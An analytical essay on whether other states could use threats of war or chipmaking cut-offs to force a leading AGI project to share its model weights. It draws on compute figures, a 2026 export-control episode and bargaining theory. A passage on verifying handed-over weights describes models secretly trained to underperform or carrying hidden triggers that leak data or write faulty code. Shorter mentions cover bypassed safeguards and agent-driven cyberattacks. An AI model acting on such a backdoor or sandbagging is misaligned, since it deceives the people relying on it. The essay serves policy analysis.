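# Threats of war and chip cut-offs as a check on a leading AGI project

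## The claim and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can, at lower cost. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and some governments have begun to treat it as a matter of national power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as one sign of a wider American belief that a race with China is already under way.

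States have usually armed or allied against any state that threatened to dominate the rest, and so kept a balance of power. If one government's project won such a race by a large enough margin, that balance might end. What could the other states do about it?

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar write that other countries "could potentially maintain the balance of power by making credible threats" against the leading country. They name two threats, war and restricting essential components for making semiconductors. The aim would be to gain access to the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a finished AI model. They add that this becomes "somewhat less likely" if the leading project is a consortium, a single project that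 several governments own and oversee.

The note contains little more than that on the subject. MacAskill and Hadshar describe it as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, from a line of research they do not currently plan to pursue, and they hold its policy conclusions weakly. Spelled out, the claim needs seven things to be true:

1. One project gains a large lead in AI.
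2. That lead could turn into domination of all other states.
3. Other states see this while they can still act.
4. They hold a threat that would hurt the leading country.
5. The leading country's government believes they would carry it out.
6. It shares the weights rather than take the harm.
7. Having the weights restores the balance.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue for the first two steps, the lead and the danger of domination, but cover the other five in a single sentence, which makes it easy to miss how much has to go right. If the first two hold, and each of the other five has, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. This is a reason not to rely on the check, though it doesn't refute a claim about what countries "could potentially" do.

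### From a lead to a world government

The danger of domination comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better AI systems, which then do the research better still. This loop can improve software, improve chip designs and increase chip production. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

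MacAskill and Hadshar begin with the question of who would control an AGI. They assume that developers can align an AI system, meaning make it behave as they intend. Someone must then decide what to align it with and write the constitution or specification. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's governing board the final say on how to interpret unclear parts of the document and whether to change it. The board would then control the AGI and, through it, the later systems that the project builds.

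If there is also a large intelligence explosion, AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. This is speculative, as they acknowledge. Even if nobody had set out to found a world government, the project would be able to decide what happened next, including whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the weights.

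The usual name for this position is a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a definition that adds permanence, so that the holder can get its way across all levers of power indefinitely. Under either definition, a state that could destroy its rivals does not have a decisive strategic advantage if they could still destroy a good part of it in return. Patell and Guest note that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions, and they say it is not at all clear that this will be possible.

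MacAskill and Hadshar say that how far a lead would go depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts and how far it can proceed without third parties outside the project. They say that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is extreme in all three respects. The dependence on third parties deserves more attention than they give it here, because outsiders can't cut off a project that needs nothing from them. The threat to withhold chipmaking components is therefore strongest when the explosion is least concentrated, and weakest in the scenario that makes people want a check. A threat of war doesn't have this problem, at least until the project can defend itself.

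Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead may stop short of domination. A single step in capability may never be enough. If AI capability were numbered in levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such wide leads may be hard to gain, because extra computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns and a follower can train its own model on the leader's outputs. A follower can also steal from the leader. In 2025, when they wrote, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three of a five-level security scale, and only level five could stop the best-resourced state attackers. They grant that better algorithms or better defences could overturn all of this.

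If a rival government's spies can copy the leading project's weights, that government has no need to threaten war to get them. Coercion therefore matters mainly when the project is secure enough to prevent theft.

Rivals might still threaten war or chip cut-offs even if a decisive strategic advantage turns out to be impossible. Patell and Guest argue that rivals may take extreme preventive action because they believe their survival is threatened, whether or not it is.

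### Seeing the lead in time

A government probably could not entirely hide a project of this size. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on why a race to superintelligence would defeat itself, argues that China would be unlikely to miss an American project close to superintelligence, because a rival could watch energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

Noticing the project is easier than judging how far along it is, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. Different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the same project. A government can estimate fairly well from a satellite photograph how much computing a data centre does, but it can tell very little about how good the resulting model is.

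Timing makes this worse, because other states have to act after the lead has become alarming but before it has made their threats harmless. MacAskill and Hadshar allow for such an interval when they say the project would gain its advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors", but it may be short. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* includes a scenario in which the software loop runs its course in months, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's.

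### Weights, compute and chips

Developers train a model by running it on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs are good. The weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can easily copy. That is why theft is a serious worry and why a government could hand the weights over in an afternoon.

A state that receives a model's weights also needs compute to run them. Compute is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. According to 80,000 Hours, production of AI chips is doubling roughly every year, so if one year's chips could run 270 million AI workers, the next year's could run about 540 million and would also provide twice the compute for training. Two states with the same weights but very different stocks of chips would not be equals,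 so whether sharing restores the balance depends on how much the receiving state can run as well as on the form of access it gets.

Chips are also much harder to get than copies of a file. The company that designs an AI chip uses specialised software to lay out the circuit, then usually sends the design to another company's factory. The factory coats a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material, and clean and inspect the wafer. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer. The wafer is then cut into chips, which other firms often test and package. The finished chips go into servers in data centres.

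Very few firms can do some of the jobs in chipmaking. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a "sole-source" dependence on Taiwan for high-end AI chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, identifies single suppliers in lithography and design software, and draws on earlier work that calls compute detectable, quantifiable and excludable. "Excludable", the most important of these terms here, means that a supplier can keep chips from a particular buyer, which nobody can do with an idea once it is public.

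Chipmaking also depends on less famous inputs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that chipmaking can involve more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron lead in equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major wafer suppliers, and Japanese firms are also important in photoresist. One missing input can halt production far downstream, so several countries have something to withhold. The United States has a good deal to withhold, since three of the four equipment makers are American, and it is also the country most likely to host the leading project.

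Forethought has written before about restraining a leading project by controlling these inputs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse listed policies on data centres and essential semiconductor components among the ways to prevent an extreme concentration of power. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which MacAskill published on the same day as the note with Hadshar, has a longer list of threats, including cyber attacks and strikes on data centres. Those threats are meant to bring the United States into a shared project in which it would keep control of most decisions. MacAskill suggests that because this demand is so mild, the threats "might not even need to be particularly credible". A government that demands the weights outright is asking for far more, so it cannot count on threats of low credibility being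 enough.

### Company, government or consortium

MacAskill and Hadshar compare a private company, a single government and a consortium as AGI developers. They think the company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because it is subject to a government that starts with far more hard power, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to.

The American developer Anthropic faced some of this pressure in February 2026. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unfettered military access to the company's model. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to tailor the model to military needs. The law behind the second threat is unclear. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act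 Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that whether the Act allowed this depended on what exactly the government was demanding.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by disabling two of its models altogether, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

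The US government could conceivably seize an AI company outright. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that the US Constitution lets the government take private property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation. Two special shares, with no claim on the company's profits, will effectively control Anthropic. A government that took only those shares might pay far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hopes to list. Porcaro expects lawsuits and sceptical judges. Engineers might also quit, and a president who acted without Congress would have a weaker legal position. The government therefore has strong power over a company, but using it would take effort.

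A government's hold over the leading company, however, does not protect the rest of the world, because a government that seizes the company becomes the leading project. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to intervene hastily if a private firm reaches AGI first. Foreign governments may see the company as part of its country's power even before a takeover. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by consistently treating the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

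A project under a single government has no higher authority at home to restrain it. That leaves only other states, which are supposed to restrain it by threatening war or chip cut-offs.

MacAskill and Hadshar give three reasons why a consortium would be harder to threaten. It would have more hard power than one country, so starting a war against it would be less appealing. It could include the whole semiconductor supply chain, so no outsider could withhold a vital component. And it would have fewer potential adversaries, since countries that might have made threats would be members.

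Whether these threats lower risk depends on whose risk is meant. The people who run the project could face an embargo or an attack, or have to surrender the weights under pressure, while a country outside the project faces the danger that nobody can apply such pressure any more. The June order against Anthropic was also open to different interpretations. People in Washington saw a government restraining a private company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats the order as the closing of a chokepoint, because a few firms in one or two countries control everyone else's access to frontier AI.

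MacAskill and Hadshar still favour the consortium. They expect its member governments to oppose any member that turns authoritarian, and they want countries outside it to receive major benefits and credible reassurances that the project will not violate their sovereignty.

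## What access to the weights would give another state

In the note for Forethought, the threats end with other countries "getting access to the model weights". A government negotiating for this access would first have to decide whether to ask for a copy of the weights on its own disks or settle for an account on somebody else's computers, which would be worth far less in a crisis.

### Four things a state could demand

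The mildest demand is a right to use the model over the internet while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, almost every country other than the United States and China uses frontier AI this way. The developer can end this access within hours, and the developer's government can order it to do so.

Because a developer handles every request, it can also weaken the service without ending it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a safety filter blocks a request to the Fable 5 model, the company tells the user and sends the request to an older model. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days. Both measures are precautions against misuse, but a state that planned its defences on a rival's servers would be showing the rival its plans, and it couldn't be sure of getting the rival's best answers.

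A state could instead ask for a copy hosted in a data centre on its own soil. Control of that copy would depend almost entirely on who holds the encryption keys. If the developer keeps them, it can shut the copy down remotely about as fast as it can close an account. If the host government has them, the developer can do little except stop sending updates. The host government could also seize the building, so a developer would want hardware that protects the weights even from people with physical access to it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government to rank what AI security most needs. Protecting weights inside secure hardware while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing them came eighth. The paper lists the module as something to design and build, so developers should not count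 on it yet.

The third demand is a copy of the weights, which the leading country could not take back. If the United States gave France a copy, for example, it could bomb or sabotage the computers running it, but it could not delete the copy just by ordering it.

Finally, a state could demand every new version as the leading project finishes it. The project could agree and later break its promise simply by withholding a version. The state would lose little at first, but more with each version it missed.

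| What the state gets | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Use through the developer's servers | The developer, or its government by order | Hours |
| A copy hosted on the state's own soil | Whoever holds the keys | Hours, if that is the developer |
| An outright copy | Nobody, short of sabotage or attack | It stays, but loses value with age |
| Each new version | The leading project | At once, though the loss builds up over months |

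### The cut-off of June 2026

The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 was a test of access through servers. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had given an early version to 200 institutions in 15 countries so they could look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of trusted organisations.

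The Commerce Department's licence order arrived three days later. It applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans lost access to both models too, because the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day the order arrived.

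The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a second possible motive, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. This claim rests on a single source.

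The legal basis for what the US government did in June was shaky. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software remotely does not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from a model as a release of the model's technology, since the user never sees the weights. It says access to the weights themselves probably is a release. The government therefore has a better legal case for blocking a transfer of weights than it had for its action in June, and a foreign state that wanted the weights would have to persuade the government, not only the company.

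America's allies got no exemption. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO both lost access without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain asked for a carve-out and was told there was "zero chance". Anthropic could not give the EU what it wanted, so the EU appealed to the White House. At the G7 summit that week, European leaders lobbied to be treated as trusted partners. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the Americans that sharing was in their "mutual interest", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). In Europe, politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, according to Shamir's *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

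On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners". There were more than 100 of them, according to the Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), and all were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

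In its own account, Anthropic does not credit allied pressure with bringing the models back. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the US government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Allied governments reportedly asked, complained and planned to spend more at home, but none of these responses amounted to a threat. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments even joined Pax Silica, the American-led scheme to secure AI supply chains, in the last week of June. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

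A 19-day interruption to a commercial product is limited evidence of how states would respond to a bid for world domination, especially since allies who expected it to end soon had little reason to threaten anybody. But it does rule out one reading of the claim, that a right to use the model through the leader's servers could hold the leader in check. The leader can end that access as soon as it starts to matter.

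### What a copy would equalise

An outright copy has no such off switch, but the two states would still differ in how much compute they had to run it.

Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future with AI, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 80% and Europe's at 5%, a ratio of sixteen to one. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share at roughly 75%, which makes the ratio fifteen to one. These figures count all machines on European soil, whoever operates them, so European governments may be able to command less than the figures suggest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China 11.5% of world compute measured by electricity but only about 5% measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

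Suppose state A has 80 units of compute, state B has 5, and both have the same weights. Each uses half its compute to run copies of the model and half to train new ones. If one unit runs a million AI workers, A has 40 million and B has 2.5 million.

How much faster does A's research go? If the work divides perfectly among the workers, A does in one month what takes B sixteen. Research rarely divides so neatly, since some steps have to wait for others. A simple way to allow for this is to let the speed of research grow as compute raised to a power α, so that A is faster by a factor of

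16^α

With α at 1 the factor is 16, with α at 0.5 it is 4, and with α at 0.25 it is 2. Nobody knows the right value for a workforce of AI researchers. It matters because a state half as fast as the leader can still compete, while a state a sixteenth as fast cannot.

Having less compute is a bigger handicap in training, because a training run takes a more or less fixed amount of computation. A run that takes three months on the half of A's compute used for training would take four years on B's half. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. B has a sixteenth of A's training compute, so it would have to wait four halvings, or 32 months, before it could match A's old run in three months. If B's compute also doubled every year, the wait would fall to about 19 months, but by then A would have moved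 on to more capable models.

Building more data centres helps a state only if it builds them faster than everyone else. The European Commission aims, in its technology package of June 2026, to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). If world AI compute kept doubling every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years, and only tripling Europe's compute would leave it with a much smaller share than it has now.

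A copy could still be useful to B, because a balance of power doesn't require equality. B only has to make itself too difficult or dangerous to dominate, for example by securing its networks and protecting its nuclear forces from a disarming strike, and it can do that without out-researching A. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that much defensive cyber work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need the best model available. It puts the cost of running an existing model for government and critical infrastructure at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, against billions for competing in frontier training. Many states could afford to run one. A copy might well give B enough to resist for a while, even with a sixteenth of the compute.

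A single copy of the weights could soon be out of date. Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so a state that received only the April weights would have been two versions behind in five months. Something similar happened to ENISA, which began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and days after Mythos 5.1 had replaced it. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested earlier Anthropic models but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, though comparable American organisations did, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. This may have been a single decision with a mundane cause, and the institute did test a new OpenAI model that same month. Still, if a developer broke a promise to keep supplying new weights, it would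 probably happen in much the same way, without an order or an announcement.

The weights also come without the methods that produced them. The developer keeps the training data, the code, the record of failed experiments and its staff's know-how. This is a serious gap with today's models, because B could run and adjust the model but would struggle to build its successor. It matters less with AGI, because a model that can do the work of an AI researcher can help to rediscover the methods, and B would have 2.5 million such researchers. But they would need compute for their experiments, and B has less of it.

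A state that wanted more than a few months of balance would therefore have to ask for new versions too, and probably for training methods and chips, which is a much larger demand than asking for the weights file alone.

### Knowing what is in the file

Suppose the leading project gives in and hands over its weights. How would B know that it had received the best model?

B can test what the file does, but it can't learn from those tests what the leader has kept back. The leader could send last quarter's model, or a version it had trained to do badly at tasks such as cyber attack. If the leader sold its best model to the public, B could compare that model with the file, but a secret government project may sell nothing. B could use estimates of the leader's computing power to detect a crude deception, such as a model ten times too small, but not a subtle one. Inspectors inside the project could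 detect more, but they would also see much that the leader wanted to keep secret, including the methods it had declined to hand over.

Hidden behaviour is harder still to rule out. A developer can train a model to act normally until a particular phrase or date appears in its input, and then to leak information or write faulty code. B could not realistically find the trigger by trying every possible input. If the trigger were a phrase of five words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^20 possible phrases, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Inspectors would instead look inside the model for signs of something odd, but the methods for doing so are imperfect, and B's security would depend on them.

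Retraining the model might not help either. People can train the safeguards out of openly released models, but safeguards are easy to find because they make the model refuse requests. B would be trying to remove something it had never seen, so it would have good reason to keep the model away from its weapons and military networks, where it most needs help.

Even an honest leader could hand over exactly what it had promised and be unable to prove it, so the transfer might not calm the state that had demanded it.

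### Getting the capability without a bargain

Theft avoids part of this problem because the thief chooses which file to take. The victim can plant a decoy but has to guess where the thief will look. A spy who stays in place can also steal each new version.

Whether another state could steal the weights depends on who runs the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that private developers may be unable to keep their weights from well-resourced states without government help. A government-led project would have that help from the start. Governments may also decide to punish theft. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted gave the highest priority to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

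Distillation is a cheaper way to obtain some of a model's capability. A developer sends another developer's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have done this to its models, and Harvard Law Review expects the US government to argue that the risk makes mere access equivalent to releasing the technology. If so, permission to use a model through servers is worth a little more than it seems, because the user keeps some of the capability after the account closes. But distillation works only on a model that outsiders can question, so a project can prevent it by keeping its best model to itself.

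States can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and no government can switch that copy off. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports tests in which the British and American government testing institutes compared its hacking ability with that of the leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On 41 recent browser vulnerabilities, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20.

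The comparison covers only cyber tasks, and the testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get such results from them. A simulated attack of the same length gives some idea of the delay between closed and open models. The Next Web reports that in April the British institute saw an early Mythos model complete such an attack in three of ten attempts. On that evidence, the best open model in July still performed worse than the best closed model had in April.

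A lag of some months is tolerable in ordinary times, but it could be the leader's whole advantage in the months-long software loop that 80,000 Hours describes. The supply of open models is also not guaranteed. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that China could restrict its companies' future releases, and that in July Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. It advises governments to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them.

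### The case against more holders

A copy of the weights can benefit the state that gets it because nobody can recall the copy and nobody outside can see what the state does with it. For the same reasons, the copy may be dangerous for everybody else.

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its service. It would not have been monitoring them if they had run the weights on their own machines.

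More holders also mean more places to steal from. If each holder has an independent 10% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 27% with three holders, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The real risk could be higher, because thieves will look for the holder with the weakest security.

Access to the weights could also intensify racing, because a state that receives them starts its own research from the leader's position. The leader then loses time that it might have spent on making its systems safe, though it might not have used the time that way.

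But withholding the weights carries similar risks. MacAskill and Hadshar think that countries that expect a world government to form without them are more likely to steal weights, take short-cuts on safety or attack. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of control "will be circumvented", in which case withholding the weights would do little more than delay other states.

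The disagreement is about whether it is more likely that one government would use sole control of AGI to dominate the rest, or that one of several holders would misuse the weights or have them stolen. Neither probability is well known. People who worry more about domination will want more states to hold the weights. But a second or third capable state probably supplies most of the check on the leader, while each added state raises the risk of theft. Sharing with a few states is therefore easier to defend than publishing the weights.

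Governments might also consider sharing less than a full copy, such as by splitting the weights so that no member of a group can run the model alone. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that the United States could offer China highly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. Controlled access would limit misuse, and China might find it worth accepting. But if the model stayed on American servers, Washington could withdraw access as quickly as it withdrew Fable 5 from its allies.

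## When a threat can extract a concession

A government that wants the leading project's weights can steal them or make the project hand them over. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling calls the first approach brute force and the second coercion. Theft counts as brute force even if nobody gets hurt. Brute force can achieve only what needs no help from the victim. A missile can destroy a data centre, but it can't retrieve a copy of the model.

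Carrying out a threat of war therefore risks destroying the thing the threat is meant to obtain. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the book, Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to learn where the money is hidden. The mate laughs because everyone present knows that a dead prisoner can't tell them. A leader could dismiss a threat to bomb its data centres for the same reason, unless it thought the attacker would be content to see the model destroyed.

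### Deterring and compelling

Coercion can aim to prevent an action, which Schelling calls deterrence, or to bring one about, for which he coined the word "compellence". He explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road only has to stay there, and anyone who wants to get past must decide whether to crash. Making the parked car move is harder, because the other driver must approach it so fast that he can no longer stop in time.

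A demand for the leader's weights is compellence. The leader alone has them and can keep it that way by doing nothing, so the state making the demand must act first. Schelling says that such a state often has to start the punishment and continue it until the other side gives in, so it must be able to withstand the harm to itself for that long. War suits this purpose badly, but an embargo suits it quite well because it does little harm in the first days and the state that imposed it can lift it.

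The demand also has to be specific. "Stay where you are" is clear enough, but "share your AI" leaves open which version, how many copies and whether the training methods come too. The demand also needs a deadline that gives the leader enough time to obey, but not so much that it may no longer need to. A government could hand over the weights file in an afternoon, but chips and know-how would take months or years to transfer, so a state that wants them as well needs a form of pressure that it can keep up for that long.

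A state could avoid some of these problems by threatening to attack only if the project crosses a stated line, as in the deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But if the project has already crossed the line, the threat is meant to make it stop, and Schelling notes that getting someone to stop an activity already under way has much of the difficulty of compellence.

Political scientists generally think compellence, or forcing a concession, is harder than deterrence. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists four reasons. The side making the threat has to move first, which makes the threat less believable. Giving in may invite more demands, it humiliates the target, and people dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something new. The last two reasons may be weaker for AI than for land, because a leader that shares its weights keeps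 its own copy and could present the transfer as a partnership.

### Why a bargain can fail

If war would do both sides so much harm, they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* describes a country, Strongland, that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville. Suppose that war would lose each of them the equivalent of a tenth of what they are fighting over. Strongland can then expect to get 70% of the value from a war and Weakville 10%, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives Strongland between 70% and 90%.

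Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that rational governments go to war for two main reasons. One is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. Before the war of 1904, Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct the mistake by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

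Both sides of a dispute over AI would have this problem. A state that had found a way to cripple the leader's data centres couldn't demonstrate it, because the leader would then fix the weakness. The leader might want to show that it was too far ahead to coerce, but a convincing demonstration would reveal its best capabilities and frighten everybody else. In one of Fearon's models, a state can say anything about its willingness to fight, but what it says changes neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. Governments may have to do something costly or dangerous before anyone believes them.

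Fearon's other reason is that nobody can enforce promises between states. A state that is growing stronger may offer its rivals good terms today, but they know it will be able to demand better terms for itself later. They may therefore attack while they still have a chance, even if they don't expect an invasion and fear only the peace terms they would later have to accept.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the change in power has to be. Let *f* be the fraction of the disputed goods that fighting destroys, and *s* the increase in the rising state's chance of winning a war if its rival waits. If both states care enough about the future, the rival prefers to fight now when

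s × (1 − f) > f

If war destroys a fifth of everything, for example, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because *s* can't exceed 1.

A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than half, but the second result also assumes that a later war would be just as destructive as one now. The prospect of that destruction protects the weaker side in the model, because the stronger side will settle for less than everything to avoid it. A project that could disarm its rivals without bloodshed, as MacAskill and Hadshar imagine, would have no such reason to settle. If its rivals expected to be left with nothing, even a 50% chance of winning a war that destroyed 60% of everything would be worth more to them than waiting. But the worst outcome in Powell's model is losing all the disputed goods. Most people would consider a nuclear war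 much worse than that, and a government that agreed would rather wait.

More information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after learning more about Hitler and concluding that it could not accept his demands. Other states might likewise become more willing to fight a leading project as they learn more about it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially unenforceable promises, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China as a series of games. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest game both sides choose sabotage, and adding the possibility of a first strike makes the contest less stable.

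### Sharing as a way out

Fearon's theory also provides the best argument for sharing the weights. He notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some sources of its new strength, since this removes its rivals' reason to attack. European states used to do something like this when one of them gained territory and let the others take compensating gains. A leader that shared its weights would be compensating its rivals in a similar way.

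Such a concession strengthens the states that receive it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A leader might likewise fear that states with a copy of its model would be better able to threaten the leader next time.

Making concessions in small steps can help avoid war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that affects their chances in war. As long as each concession changes those chances only slightly, the states never fight. A large enough jump in those chances can start a war. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of everything, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points. Giving another state a copy of the weights might cause a fairly small jump if that state had only a sixteenth of the leader's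 computing power, as Europe roughly does compared with the United States. This would make the copy less useful to the state that received it and easier for the leader to concede.

### What each side has to weigh

A simple model makes the leader's choice clearer. Let *C* be the loss it would suffer if the other state carried out its threat, *p* the chance it gives to that happening if it refuses, and *D* the value it would give up by sharing. It should concede if

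p × C > D

Suppose *C* is 100 and the leader would lose 40 by transferring the weights outright. It should concede only if it thinks the chance of punishment is more than 40%. If it would lose only 10 by meeting the demand, the threshold is 10%.

This explains MacAskill's remark that threats meant to bring the United States into a shared project might not need to be very credible. His proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes and require only a simple majority for most decisions, so *D* would be small.

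The state making the threat has its own decision to make if the leader refuses. Let *q* be the chance that carrying out the threat would prevent domination, *L* the loss it expects from domination and *K* the cost of acting. It should act only if

q × L > K

The leader's *p* is largely its guess about whether this condition holds, though that guess doesn't have to assume that the governments making the threat will calculate coolly. Schelling observes that a threat which would also hurt the side making it can still work if the target believes it. Governments can make their threats more believable by giving up the freedom to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. For example, a parliament could pass a law that stopped exports to the leading country on a fixed date, so that a minister who lost his nerve would need a new vote to keep them going. This raises *p*, but it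 also makes a mistake about the leader's intentions harder to correct.

### A limited period

These quantities change as the project advances. At first, other governments may not expect domination. Patell and Guest list three things those governments could doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy other states. A government that thought each of these 40% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of all three at about 6%. At 80% each, the chance would be about half.

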